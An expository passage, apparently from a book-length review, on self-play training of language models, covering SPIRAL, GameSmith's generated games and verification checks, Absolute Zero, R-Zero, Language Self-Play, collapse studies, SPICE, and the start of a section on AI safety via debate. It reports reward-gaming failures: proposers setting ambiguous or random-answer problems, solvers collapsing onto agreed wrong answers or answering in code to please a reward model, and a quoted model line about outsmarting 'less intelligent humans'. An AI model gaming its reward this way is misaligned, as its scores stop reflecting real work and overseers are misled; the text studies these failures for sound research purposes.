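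Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also suggest that reinforcement learning should at least improve a model more than putting a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no further training. SPIRAL beat the untrained 4-billion-parameter model by 9.5 points on GPQA-Diamond and 11.3 points on MMLU-Pro, even though the untrained model was given worked examples on both benchmarks.

A more precise way to ask the question is to give a model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

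$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a base model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time, it averages 5 per cent with one attempt at each and 99.4 per cent with 100 attempts. Suppose training raises its success rate on the first problem to 60 per cent and lowers the second to zero. The model becomes more reliable with one attempt, averaging 30 per cent, but with 100 attempts its average falls to 50 per cent because it can no longer solve the second problem.

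Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) ran this comparison in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* on Absolute Zero, a different kind of self-play in which one model sets coding problems and also solves them. The trained models did better than the base models with few attempts but worse with many. This is the expected result if self-play mostly makes a model choose its existing solutions more reliably. However, the drop with many attempts was not statistically significant, and they tested only two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

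Chae and colleagues also argue formally that self-play can't produce a solution that the base model gives zero probability. This is true but rules out very little, since a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. The practical limit is that training can't reward a solution until the model happens to write it, which may never happen for a long and unusual proof.

SPIRAL's published scores can't settle whether the model gained new skill or learned to use existing ability more reliably, because they all measure average success on a single attempt. The maths gains look mostly like existing ability used more reliably. The case for new skill is stronger in the games themselves, where a model that could barely finish a round went on to do well with extra cards and a bigger board. The distinction may not matter much to someone who only wants a better model, but it matters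 a great deal for Schaul's hope of improvement without end, because unused ability eventually runs out. Liu and colleagues did find that the gains began to level off with longer training. That could mean the model had little unused ability left, or just that there is only so much to learn from three simple games, which is one reason to try larger sets of games.

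## Games written by a model: GameSmith

A model gradually runs out of things to learn from SPIRAL's three games, even though they can supply unlimited transcripts. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran self-play on those games with Qwen3-4B-Base. Draws rose from 7 per cent of games in the first 20 updates to 25 per cent in the last 20, and a drawn game gives little information about which moves were good.

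More transcripts of the same few games don't solve this. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) studied single-player tasks such as sorting lists and solving Sudoku, where a program sets new problems and checks the answers. It trained each of four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 kinds of task, with otherwise identical settings. All four models did better on 50 kinds of task they had never practised when they were trained on more kinds. The gain came from variety, since even one kind of task can generate any number of problems.

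Variety takes a lot of work, though. Zeng and colleagues built all 400 of their tasks by hand because leading models had trouble writing clear instructions and answer checkers that could handle unexpected answers. GameSmith has a language model write the games anyway, and puts most of its effort into checking them.

### Code that runs but plays the wrong game

The easiest way to check generated code is to run it. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), many projects test generated coding environments this way or with unit tests. But a game can run without errors and still not be the game that was intended.

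In a made-up card game called Last Digit, each player gets two cards numbered from 1 to 9, and they bet. If nobody folds, each hand is worth the last digit of its sum, and the higher digit wins. A 7 and an 8 make 15, so that hand is worth 5 and loses to a 2 and a 7, worth 9. If the code compares the digits the wrong way round, the game still deals, takes bets and finishes normally, but it pays the player with the lower digit at showdown. Training on it would reward a model for betting on hands that should lose. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) reports this effect in controlled tests on maths, tool calls and code, where optimising against buggy scoring programs produced wrong answers with high scores.

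*Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced GG-Bench, a test of how well language models play unfamiliar games. OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules and code for 1,000 two-player games, at a cost of $1,162. Filters removed games that crashed, ran past 100 moves, or gave a better-trained player no clear advantage over a weaker one, leaving only 126. When GPT-4o wrote the games, 10 passed the filters, and eight of those were nearly identical to noughts and crosses.

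None of these filters compares the code with the rules. Verma and colleagues did that by hand for ten of the 126 games that passed and found all ten correct. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because even if a quarter of the games were wrong, a sample of ten would contain no wrong games about 6 per cent of the time.

Faulty environments are also worse for training. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 practice websites, but only 48.6 per cent of the tasks on them were possible. Checking and repair raised this to 94.8 per cent. When they left out the step that looks for impossible tasks, the success rate of a small web-using model trained on the sites fell from 58.7 to 38.5 per cent.

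### One game through every check

GameSmith starts from *templates*, which are fixed code that handles dealing and betting in card games, controls what each player sees, and turns the result into +1, −1 or 0. Its three templates correspond to SPIRAL's three games: placing marks on a grid, betting on hidden cards, and swapping goods. The generated code supplies only what the template leaves out. For a card game like Last Digit, this is one function that gives the value of a hand and another that writes out the rules.

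GPT-5 plays two roles. As designer, it writes the rules in English, lists the settings that can vary, and explains what kind of deduction the game needs. As engineer, it writes the missing functions. If a test fails, the model receives the output and tries again, with up to five attempts in all.

Most of the tests use *seed-paired replay*. Two copies of a game start from the same random seed, so they deal the same cards, and a program feeds the same moves to both. Any difference between them must come from the code. The faults in the table below are invented, but the last column gives the number of real games that each check rejected.

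| Check | What the check compares or runs | A fault it would catch in Last Digit | Games rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Cards shown as numbers, then as letters | Ties go to the first player, but only with letters | 0 |
| Rule change | Normal rules, then "lower digit wins" | The new setting has no effect | 0 |
| Outcome | Random moves and illegal moves | The game offers "match" as a move, then refuses it | 0 |
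| Hidden information | The same game with different cards for the opponent | The rules text gives away the opponent's digit | 0 |
| Playability | Two simple programs that play to win | Every hand is worth 0, so every showdown is a tie | 1 |
| Agreement | A second version of the code, written from the same rules | The lower digit wins | 1 |
| Duplicate | An accepted game with similar statistics | Last Digit is an old game under a new name | 3 |

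For the agreement check, Qwen3-32B, a model from a different family, writes the game again from the designer's rules without seeing the engineer's code. The two versions then play from 60 shared seeds, and the game is rejected if any result differs. This check caught only one real game, whose rules were ambiguous, so Li and colleagues tested all the checks except the duplicate one by planting 30 faults in SPIRAL's games. Together the checks caught all 30, but only the agreement check caught a reversed winner, because with the winner reversed the scores still add up to zero, the game still ends, and "lower digit wins" still produces the opposite result from the normal rules.

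The duplicate check could well reject Last Digit. One of the accepted games, Modular Sum Showdown, adds up the cards and keeps the remainder after division by some number. If that number is 10 and both games use the same cards, they will match on all 60 seeds.

If Last Digit passes, GameSmith expands it into a *family* of variants. An encoding variant shows the cards as letters, a rule variant lets the lower digit win, and a size variant deals three cards each. The full collection has 29 families (26 new games and SPIRAL's three) and 336 variants. The variant count overstates the variety, because 173 of them change only how the game looks on the page. The other 163 change its rules or size.

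The designer proposed 80 games and 75 passed the replay tests, but only 26 entered the collection. The listed rejections account for only a few of the 49 games that passed but were left out. GameSmith's acceptance rate of about a third isn't really comparable with GG-Bench's rate of an eighth, because GG-Bench's model had to write whole games, while GameSmith's templates prevent many faults before the engineer starts.

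The checks also missed some differences between the games and their rules. Li and colleagues compared ten accepted games with their rules by hand and found that eight matched exactly. Of the other two, one added an ending that wasn't in the rules, and one rounded its scores, which changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases. The researchers suggest that a stronger second model would be more likely to expose such differences. A stronger model may not help with the rounding, because the template specifies whole-number scores, so the second version probably had to round as well.

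Other projects use different checks. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) accepts a generated task only if the task's own reference solution earns full reward. This proves that the task is possible, but not that wrong solutions fail. *GameGen-Verifier* (Jia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests rules that rarely come up in ordinary play. It puts a running game directly into a chosen situation, such as a fight with the final boss, makes a few moves and checks the result. It agreed with human judgement up to 92.2 per cent of the time, compared with 58.8 per cent for a model that had to play its way there. However, a model judges most of the results from screenshots and logs, so the verdicts aren't fully grounded.

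### A baseline for games that rarely come up

SPIRAL's baselines adjust too slowly for training on hundreds of variants, because they move only 5 per cent of the way towards each new score. If the first player of Last Digit averages 0.4 and the baseline starts at 0, the baseline will have reached only about 0.09 after five plays. A run with three games plays each one often enough for its baseline to catch up soon, but a GameSmith run plays most variants only a few times.

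GameSmith's replacement is called CRAB, for *corpus-regularised advantage baseline*. It plays each chosen variant five times in a batch and blends those results with a prediction from the rest of the collection:

$$b_i = \frac{(K-1)\,\bar y_{-i} + \kappa\, m}{(K-1)+\kappa}$$

Here $K$ is the number of games of this variant in the batch from this seat, and $\bar y_{-i}$ is the average score of all of them except game $i$. The prediction $m$, called the *prior*, is the sum of one weight for each rule setting, size setting and seat. These weights are fitted on earlier batches, so the prior can give an estimate for a variant the model has never played. $\kappa$ sets how much the prior counts, and the main runs use $\kappa = 4$.

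Suppose the model plays Last Digit five times from the first seat, wins four and loses one, and the prior is 0.1. For each win, the other four scores average 0.5, so the baseline is $(4 \times 0.5 + 4 \times 0.1)/8 = 0.3$ and the win gets a weight of 0.7. For the loss, the other four scores average 1, so the baseline is 0.55 and the weight is −1.55.

Li and colleagues froze a partly trained model and measured how far each baseline was from the true average. The mean squared error was 0.240 for the batch alone, 0.129 for the prior alone and 0.096 for the blend. The best $\kappa$ was about 8, but 4 worked nearly as well.

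CRAB also estimates how good the player's position is, on a scale from −1 to 1, and subtracts half of that estimate from the weight. A player dealt an excellent hand therefore gets less credit for winning. If the estimate is 0.6, the weight of 0.7 in the example falls to 0.4.

In self-play on the generated games, CRAB raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average over 13 benchmarks from 62.5 to 64.9. SPIRAL's baseline reached only 62.7 and spent most of the run below its starting point. Sharing information between variants seems to matter more than the exact blend of the prior and averaged results. When each variant was played only once per update, CRAB had no other results to average and had to rely on the prior, but it still reached 65.0. The estimate of the position, which SPIRAL's method lacks, could also have helped.

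### How much came from the teacher

Self-play was the second stage of training. In the first, called *distillation*, Qwen3-32B played the generated games against itself, and the smaller models learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. The three middle columns below give scores for models trained to imitate this teacher, using the same amount of text from different sources. The scores are averages over the 13 benchmarks, which cover maths, general knowledge, logic and keeping track of objects.

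| Model | Start | Non-game problems | SPIRAL's three games | GameSmith games | GameSmith games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 19.4 points, 17 of them through distillation from a model eight times its size. Most of those 17 points depended little on the new games, because the same teacher produced gains of about 15 points with SPIRAL's games or with no games. The generated games added about 2 points, and self-play added another 2.4. The self-play gain may be slightly overstated, because the self-play scores come from the best of seven saved versions of the model, while the distillation scores come from the end of training.

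As a further control, Li and colleagues deleted the teacher's reasoning and trained the models only on its moves. Qwen3-4B-Base learned to answer immediately, and its score fell to 28.8, far below where it had started. The other three models often answered exam questions in the format of a game move.

The 2-point gain from the generated games still matters. The non-game problems came from eight existing datasets with known answers, and the teacher's wrong solutions had been removed. The games needed no answers, yet they led to better results than the non-game problems on three of the four models. On the fourth, Mistral-Nemo, the non-game problems did better by almost 6 points.

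For Qwen3-4B-Base, the advantage over SPIRAL's games came mainly from maths, where the score was 6.1 points higher, while the logic score was 2.1 points lower. Li and colleagues point out that many of the new card and trading games involve arithmetic, such as sums and remainders, which plausibly explains the gain in maths. If so, the content of the games may matter as much as their number.

### How varied the games are

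To isolate the effect of the number of games, Li and colleagues kept the number of transcripts fixed and varied the number of families in the distillation stage. The average score rose from 59.1 with 4 families to 63.5 with 23, with the largest gain between 4 and 8. With all 29 families, adding transcripts raised the score up to about 1,000 transcripts, after which it stayed flat. These results fit those of Zeng and colleagues and give some support to Schaul's case for many narrow games, but the differences are small. The models trained on 23 families averaged a point more than the main model trained on all 29, so a gap of one point may mean very little.

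Training on the new games also produced better players. On 54 variants that neither model had trained on, the GameSmith model won 42.5 per cent of its matches against an ordinary instruction-tuned model, and the SPIRAL model won 33.5 per cent. But the GameSmith model had an advantage because it had practised other versions of the same games. It also led before self-play, by 39.7 to 26.7 per cent.

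The collection has 336 variants, but their mechanics amount to only about 9 distinct kinds by the Vendi score, which estimates how many different items a set contains. SPIRAL's three games score 2.5. The variety covers board positions, card rankings and the value of goods. Every game has two players with strictly opposed scores, who choose from a set of permitted moves. Even in the trading games, players pick swaps from a list and never have to persuade anyone. No game requires a player to describe something, explain it, ask a useful question or help a partner, so Taboo wouldn't fit any of the templates.

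Dropping the templates doesn't automatically solve this. GG-Bench's model could invent any two-player game that works as text, but games that were easy to program were more likely to pass the filters. Number games rose from 20 to 37 per cent of the collection, while combat games fell from 31 to 9 per cent. One filter also removed games with too many possible moves to train on, which was a particular problem for word games.

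*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with SPIRAL, gives the model much more freedom. The model in training writes complete single-player games, including the code that awards the score, and then learns by playing them. The games have to pass only syntax and execution checks, so a game that rewards the wrong answer could get through. Even so, a 30-billion-parameter model averaged 58.3 on eight benchmarks, compared with 53.0 after training on the hand-made tasks of Zeng and colleagues. Each time the model designed a game, it received a document about maths or science to work from. Without these documents, the games' diversity fell from 0.68 to 0.04 on a Vendi-based measure, where 1 would mean that every game was different.

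## Models that set their own problems: what keeps training stable

In SPADE, a model writes whole games. A model can also write one problem at a time, such as a short program whose output has to be predicted. This makes a game with two roles. The *proposer* writes a problem, the *solver* answers it several times, and some procedure decides which answers are right. The solver scores by answering correctly and the proposer by setting problems the solver finds difficult, so the problems should get harder as the solver improves. Usually one model plays both roles under different prompts.

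Rewarding a model for setting difficult problems is risky, because the easiest way to defeat a solver is to write a bad problem. Designers often respond by giving little or no reward for problems that the solver never gets right. This doesn't rule out problems with random answers, such as predicting the output of a program that tosses a coin and prints the result. A solver that guesses will be right about half the time, however long it trains. That success rate makes the problem look ideally difficult, even though there is nothing in it to learn.

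### Absolute Zero: Python decides

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used Python to determine the correct answers. Suppose the proposer writes a program that doubles a number and adds 1, and chooses 4 as the input. Python runs the program and returns 9. The solver may then have to predict the 9, find an input that makes the program return 9, or write the program itself from a description and some input-output pairs. In this last kind of problem, half of the pairs stay hidden until the end, so a program that just lists the visible pairs will fail.

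Before a problem enters training, Python checks that the program runs, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output twice. The second run is meant to reject programs with random output, like the coin toss. But two tosses match half the time, so the check would let through half of all coin-toss programs, and one in ten programs that print a random digit. Ten runs would let through only 1 in 512 coin-toss programs, but would take five times as much compute.

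If $\bar r$ is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With eight attempts, a problem gets a reward of 0.875 if the solver is right once, 0.5 if it is right four times, and 0.125 if it is right seven times. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, though the reward is highest for problems the solver only rarely gets right. Chae and colleagues tried a version that peaks at a success rate of one half, and accuracy fell by 2 per cent.

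The run starts from one trivial program that returns its input unchanged. After that, the proposer receives some of its earlier problems each time and has to write a different one. The scores below are averages over three coding and six maths benchmarks.

| Model | Code, before and after | Maths, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
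| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The middle Qwen model averaged 50.4 overall, compared with 48.6 for the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Maths improved far more than code, even though all the practice problems were in coding. Some of the maths gain probably came from ability the Qwen models already had, since a Qwen2.5 model also improved a great deal at maths when its rewards were random. Llama gained much less.

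Learning to set problems contributed little in a test on the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model scored 39.8 before training and 46.8 after full training. It reached 45.4 when it was rewarded for solving problems but not for writing them. Leaving out earlier problems as examples had a larger effect, lowering the score to 43.8.

Zhao and colleagues also report an "uh-oh moment", in which the Llama model wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One odd passage from a fairly weak model is little evidence of anything. But Python checks only the answer, so this score would not discourage such reasoning.

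### R-Zero: the most common answer decides

A maths question in ordinary words gives Python nothing to run. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, let the solver vote instead. It answers each question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label, meaning the answer that training treats as correct. The proposer and solver are separate models that start as copies of the same one. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match the label, the proposer earns

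$$1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|$$

minus a penalty for writing many similar questions in one batch. The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and a filter keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree. The solver trains on these and gets 1 for each answer that matches the label.

This is much like a reward for a success rate of one half, except that $\hat p$ measures agreement rather than correctness. If five answers out of ten are "12", the proposer gets the full reward whether the true answer is 12 or 15. The proposer therefore learns to find questions that split the vote, and one way to do that is to ask ambiguous ones. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the labels, 79 per cent were right after the first round of training, 69 per cent after the second and 63 per cent after the third.

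The solver still improved over seven maths benchmarks, with Qwen3-4B-Base rising from 42.6 to 49.9 and Qwen3-8B-Base from 48.6 to 53.7. (Another table in the paper puts the smaller model's final score at 49.1, which fits the 6.49-point gain in the abstract.) Absolute Zero reached 46.4 and 52.7 on the same models, so for a few rounds, training on a vote that was often wrong gave better maths results than training on a grounded score, though the vote-trained solver had the advantage of practising on maths questions. With an untrained proposer, the smaller model reached only 45.0, so learning to set problems mattered more here than in Absolute Zero.

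Training the smaller model on maths problems with human labels gave an average score of about 50.6, less than a point above R-Zero. It is a little suspicious that R-Zero's labels, with so many errors, work nearly as well as human ones. The most likely reason is again that much of the training draws out ability the model already has, which doesn't require every label to be right.

The improvement didn't last at any model size. The 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round. The 4-billion-parameter model peaked after the third, at 49.1, and fell to 46.5 after the fourth. Wrong labels can't fully explain the decline, because the smaller model began to get worse when about 71 per cent of its labels were still right, while the larger one was still improving when only 49 per cent were right. These percentages are based on checks by Gemini, which marked more labels wrong than GPT-4o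 had. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on its own output also reduces its variety or exaggerates its biases.

They also tried using one shared model to both write and solve the problems. Its score peaked at 47.3 after the first round and fell to 43.9 by the fourth, with only a third of its labels right. They think a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but it checks answers by running Python code, so its labels don't depend on the model's own judgment.

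### Language Self-Play: a rating enters the score

Requests such as "explain how a Montessori classroom works" have no single right answer to vote on, so *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* uses a separate reward model to score each answer. The solver is trained to raise this score, and the proposer's reward is the negative of the solver's average score, which makes the game zero-sum.

In some runs the play eventually turned into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, which scored well but wasn't useful. A KL penalty discouraged the proposer from writing meaningless strings but didn't solve this. Adding a rating from a frozen copy of the original model fixed the problem. The frozen copy gives up to seven points for qualities such as a clear request and a useful, well-organised answer. Both players receive the rating, so the proposer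 now gains from sensible requests as well as difficult ones, and the game is no longer zero-sum.

None of the seven points is awarded for factual accuracy. After 1,000 rounds, one request was for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. The solver wrote that this was very challenging, then produced a tidy design. It also wrote that the pressure at that depth is about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when it is actually about 11 times.

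The model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those of the original version. Ties count separately, so two equal models would each win a third of the time.

| Training | Wins, starting from the original model | Wins, starting from the model trained on human data |
|---|---|---|
| Human data only | 40.9% | 40.9% |
| Self-play, zero-sum | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| Self-play with the added rating | 40.6% | 43.1% |

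Self-play starting from the original model did about as well as training on a dataset of human requests, and the rating made hardly any difference. Self-play helped more as a second stage of training. Most of that gain came from open-ended conversation, where wins rose from 28.7 to 46.3 per cent, while results on another set of chatbot requests got worse. A later version of the paper, for a 2026 conference, also reports improvements in maths and coding. Training with the rating could reportedly go on "effectively, indefinitely", but a run can avoid nonsense for a long time without improving the model.

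### Which problems get in, and who marks the answers

These systems differ both in how they mark answers and in which problems they let into training, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied them independently in *Survive or Collapse*. Qwen3-4B-Base played both proposer and solver for up to 700 steps. The proposer wrote a Python program and an input, and the solver predicted the output.

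The solver received either a grounded score, for matching Python's output, or an agreement score. The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's success rate, which was measured against Python's output in the grounded version and against the proposer's own claim about the output in the ungrounded version. A *gate* admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, much as in Absolute Zero. With the gate off, any proposal in a readable format could enter training.

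Pu and colleagues repeated all their experiments in a toy language with 15 operations on two whole numbers. For example, MAX(x, NEG(y)) is the larger of $x$ and $-y$, so it gives 5 when $x$ is 3 and $y$ is −5. The language can't have been in the model's earlier training data, and every valid expression has exactly one answer.

| Gate | Proposer's score | Solver's score | Python accuracy | Toy-language accuracy |
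|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before training* | | | *about 0.14* | *about 0.53* |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python tasks, every model trained without the gate ended up far worse than it began. When the gate was used, a solver trained without correct answers did almost as well as one whose answers were checked with Python.

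### How agreement teaches a mistake

Suppose the solver answers a question 16 times, giving the same wrong answer 12 times and the correct answer four times. Each answer's agreement score is the fraction of the 16 answers that match it, including itself.

| | Each of the 12 wrong answers | Each of the 4 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement score | 12/16 = 0.75 | 4/16 = 0.25 |
| Minus the average, 0.625 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
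| Grounded score | 0 | 1 |
| Minus the average, 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 |

Training on agreement makes the error more likely. The next time the question is asked, perhaps 14 of the 16 answers share the error, and each of those earns 0.875. Once all 16 agree, every answer earns 1 and none beats the average, so training on the question no longer changes the model. The error then remains unless training on other questions happens to remove it.

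More generally, if a share $p_i$ of the answers are answer $i$, its score minus the average is

$$p_i - \sum_j p_j^2$$

The sum is a weighted average of the shares, so it can't be larger than the largest share. This means the share of the most common answer never falls, whether that answer is right or wrong. The most common answer doesn't need a majority. Three correct answers among 13 different mistakes earn 3/16 each, while each mistake earns 1/16. A clean program has one correct output and many possible wrong ones, so mistakes tend to scatter. This may be how the gated models learned from agreement although they began with only 14 per cent of answers right.

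### Two routes to collapse

Without the gate, the solvers trained on agreement learned to settle on a shared answer, which was easier than working out what a program does. A solver that answered "0" to everything, for instance, would get full marks for agreement on every question. Within about 200 steps on Python, the models' agreement scores were close to 1 and their accuracy was close to 0. Pu and colleagues found that once the solver had settled on a wrong answer, ambiguous problems scored higher than clean ones, so low scores did not limit the influence of bad problems on training.

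A solver with a grounded score can't gain from agreeing with itself, but the solver still collapsed on Python for another reason. The proposer wrote programs whose output depended on the arbitrary order in which Python stores some data, on how it displays decimals, or on side effects. The score was still grounded, but it no longer rewarded reasoning. A solver could reason perfectly about such a program and still be marked wrong, because Python might print something different on the next run.

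One of these failures happened faster when the proposer had access to the truth. When the solver trained on agreement and the gate was off, the model collapsed in fewer steps with a grounded proposer than with an ungrounded one. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox" and attribute it to the grounded proposer writing cleaner, better-structured programs, on which the solver could more easily reach a consensus. The solver never received the truth, so nothing in its training pushed the consensus towards the right answer.

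This is plausible, but it rests on how quickly two Python runs declined, and both ended near zero. In the toy language, the final scores suggest the opposite, since accuracy fell to 0.38 with the grounded proposer and to 0.18 with the ungrounded one. With the gate on, a grounded proposer did no harm in either language.

### Loosening the gate

Pu and colleagues then let each bad program through with a fixed probability, using the ungrounded proposer and the agreement score.

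| Chance that a bad program gets in | Accuracy on Python outputs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 |
| 5% | 0.668 |
| 20% | 0.651 |
| 40% | 0.004 |

The gap between the agreement score and the true accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44 as soon as 5 per cent of bad programs got in, well before the test results showed any problem. The damage took even longer to appear on a broader mix of tests. At 40 per cent, the model could no longer predict outputs at all, but its score on the mix was 0.33, slightly above its starting level. The score fell below that level only at 70 per cent.

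Theory for a fixed set of problems predicts that a model can still learn as long as the checker does better than chance. This gate did so at every setting below 100 per cent. In self-play, though, the bad programs also affect what the proposer writes next, so errors can compound.

The exact thresholds are uncertain. In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then let in 5 per cent of bad programs. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.48, compared with 0.69 for the run that stayed strict. Letting in the same share from the start had lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Either letting in bad programs late does much more harm than letting them in from the start, or results vary a lot from run to run.

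In Schaul's terms, a strict gate protects the feedback but does little for coverage, because it doesn't keep the model supplied with new problems. Learning was fast for the first 160 steps, then slowed as the model mostly practised old problems, and stopped after about 440. By the end, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's attempts were entering the pool. Loosening the gate didn't help, because the shortage came mainly from problems that were too easy or too hard for the solver.

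### How far the result reaches

Without the gate, grounded scores failed in Python but held roughly steady in the toy language, where the solvers ended at 0.50 and 0.58 after starting at 0.53. Agreement scores failed without the gate in both. Pu and colleagues explain that the toy language already does what the gate would do, since its expressions can't have ambiguous outputs. Their conclusion that no reward they tested is enough without the gate therefore applies to Python and similarly messy environments, but isn't quite true of the toy language.

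Even so, the toy-language solvers without the gate didn't clearly learn anything. The gated ones reached about 0.6. Because the test has only 150 questions, a score can easily be several points off by chance, but the fall to 0.18 is far too large to be explained that way.

The choice of proposer reward may matter as well. Under the paper's definition, the proposer gets the full reward of 1 for a problem that the solver never gets right, whereas in Absolute Zero it gets nothing. Without a gate, the paper's reward encourages the proposer to write impossible problems. A reward like Absolute Zero's might have slowed the collapse, though the proposer would still be rewarded for problems with random answers, such as the result of a coin toss.

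The gated models did have some outside help. The gate runs every program, which gives the system a grounded signal about which questions have a definite answer, though it doesn't reveal the answer. R-Zero has no such signal, because its filter depends on the same votes as its labels. The filter can drop a question on which the answers scatter, but it keeps one on which six out of ten answers make the same mistake. A Python gate would also admit a clean program that most attempts get wrong in the same way. In these experiments, with one model of 4 billion parameters, that evidently didn't happen often enough to cause a collapse.

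### Problems from documents

A different remedy is to bring in material that the model didn't write. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, gave the proposer passages from 20,000 documents, mostly about maths and general reasoning. The proposer wrote a question and took the answer from the passage, and the solver had to answer without seeing the passage. This gave the proposer an advantage over the solver, even though they were the same model.

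The proposer's reward depends on the variance $V$ of the solver's results, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(V-0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

The proposer earns the full reward of 1 when half of the answers are right, which gives a variance of 0.25. With eight answers, it earns 0.37 if one is right and 0.04 if none are. The penalty for an invalid question is 0.1.

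| Model | Before | After SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 32.4 |

These are averages over maths and general reasoning benchmarks. SPICE beat both R-Zero and Absolute Zero on all four models when the same team ran all three methods. Without the documents, the gains were limited.

The team also tested each role against a fixed version of the other. Later proposers cut a fixed solver's success rate from 55 to 35 per cent, and later solvers raised their success rate against a fixed proposer from 55 to 85 per cent. This is better evidence of progress than a steady success rate during training, but the fixed solver's rate could have fallen partly because later proposers wrote worse questions.

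This can happen because a document doesn't guarantee a good question. The proposer might ask what "the committee" decided, which nobody could know without the passage. If such a question has four options, a solver that guesses will be right about a quarter of the time, and two right answers out of eight earn the proposer 0.82. The proposer is instructed to write questions that are solvable without the document, but the reward does little to enforce this. The proposer can also misread the passage. Giving a solver the passage and rejecting questions it still gets wrong would catch some misreadings, but not the question about the committee.

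Other projects apply the two roles to new kinds of tasks. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that search for information, and reports that they match or beat strong systems trained on curated questions. *LongZero* (2026) does something similar for reasoning over long texts.

### Whether there is anything left to learn

Outside material can also make the problems more varied. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) had models write 1,000 requests each and measured the variety with the Vendi score. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1. When the prompts drew on a set of 175 human-written requests, the score rose to 29.1, higher than the human set's own 20.0. Generating all the requests from a single example gave less variety. Varied requests can still be nonsense, so a high score doesn't show that they are useful.

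Yu and colleagues also give an example of how quickly repeated self-training stops helping much. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 over three rounds of training on labels it had produced itself, but further rounds added little or lowered the score.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisit Self-Play and Self-Evolve From A Computational Complexity and Information-Theory Perspective* that self-play keeps improving a model only if the problems the model makes contain new information it can learn. A problem the solver has mastered contains no such information, and neither does a coin toss, which is unpredictable but has no pattern to learn. Finzi and colleagues drew the same distinction with their rows of cells.

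Success rates are a poor guide to whether a problem can teach the solver anything, because they can't distinguish a hard problem from one with a random answer. A more direct test is to train on a problem and see whether the solver gets better at similar ones, but doing this for every problem would take a great deal of compute. Yu and colleagues propose a signal that needs less compute, though they haven't yet tested it in a full system. They would track how uncertain the model is about each new batch, move to less familiar topics when the uncertainty keeps falling, and retire old problems that the model has become sure of. This should remove problems that have become too easy, but it could also keep the coin toss in the pool indefinitely, because practice won't make a well-calibrated solver more certain of the outcome.

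## Debate before a weaker judge

A Python script can check a program's output, but not the quality of a research plan or a piece of advice. A person or a model has to judge those, and the policy can raise its score by learning what misleads the judge. Debate keeps the judge but adds a second player, which scores by convincing the judge that the first player's answer is wrong.

### Why honesty might win

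*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to train systems that know more than their trainers. Two copies of a model see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the model trains by self-play. After training, the model can give its opening answer without a debate.

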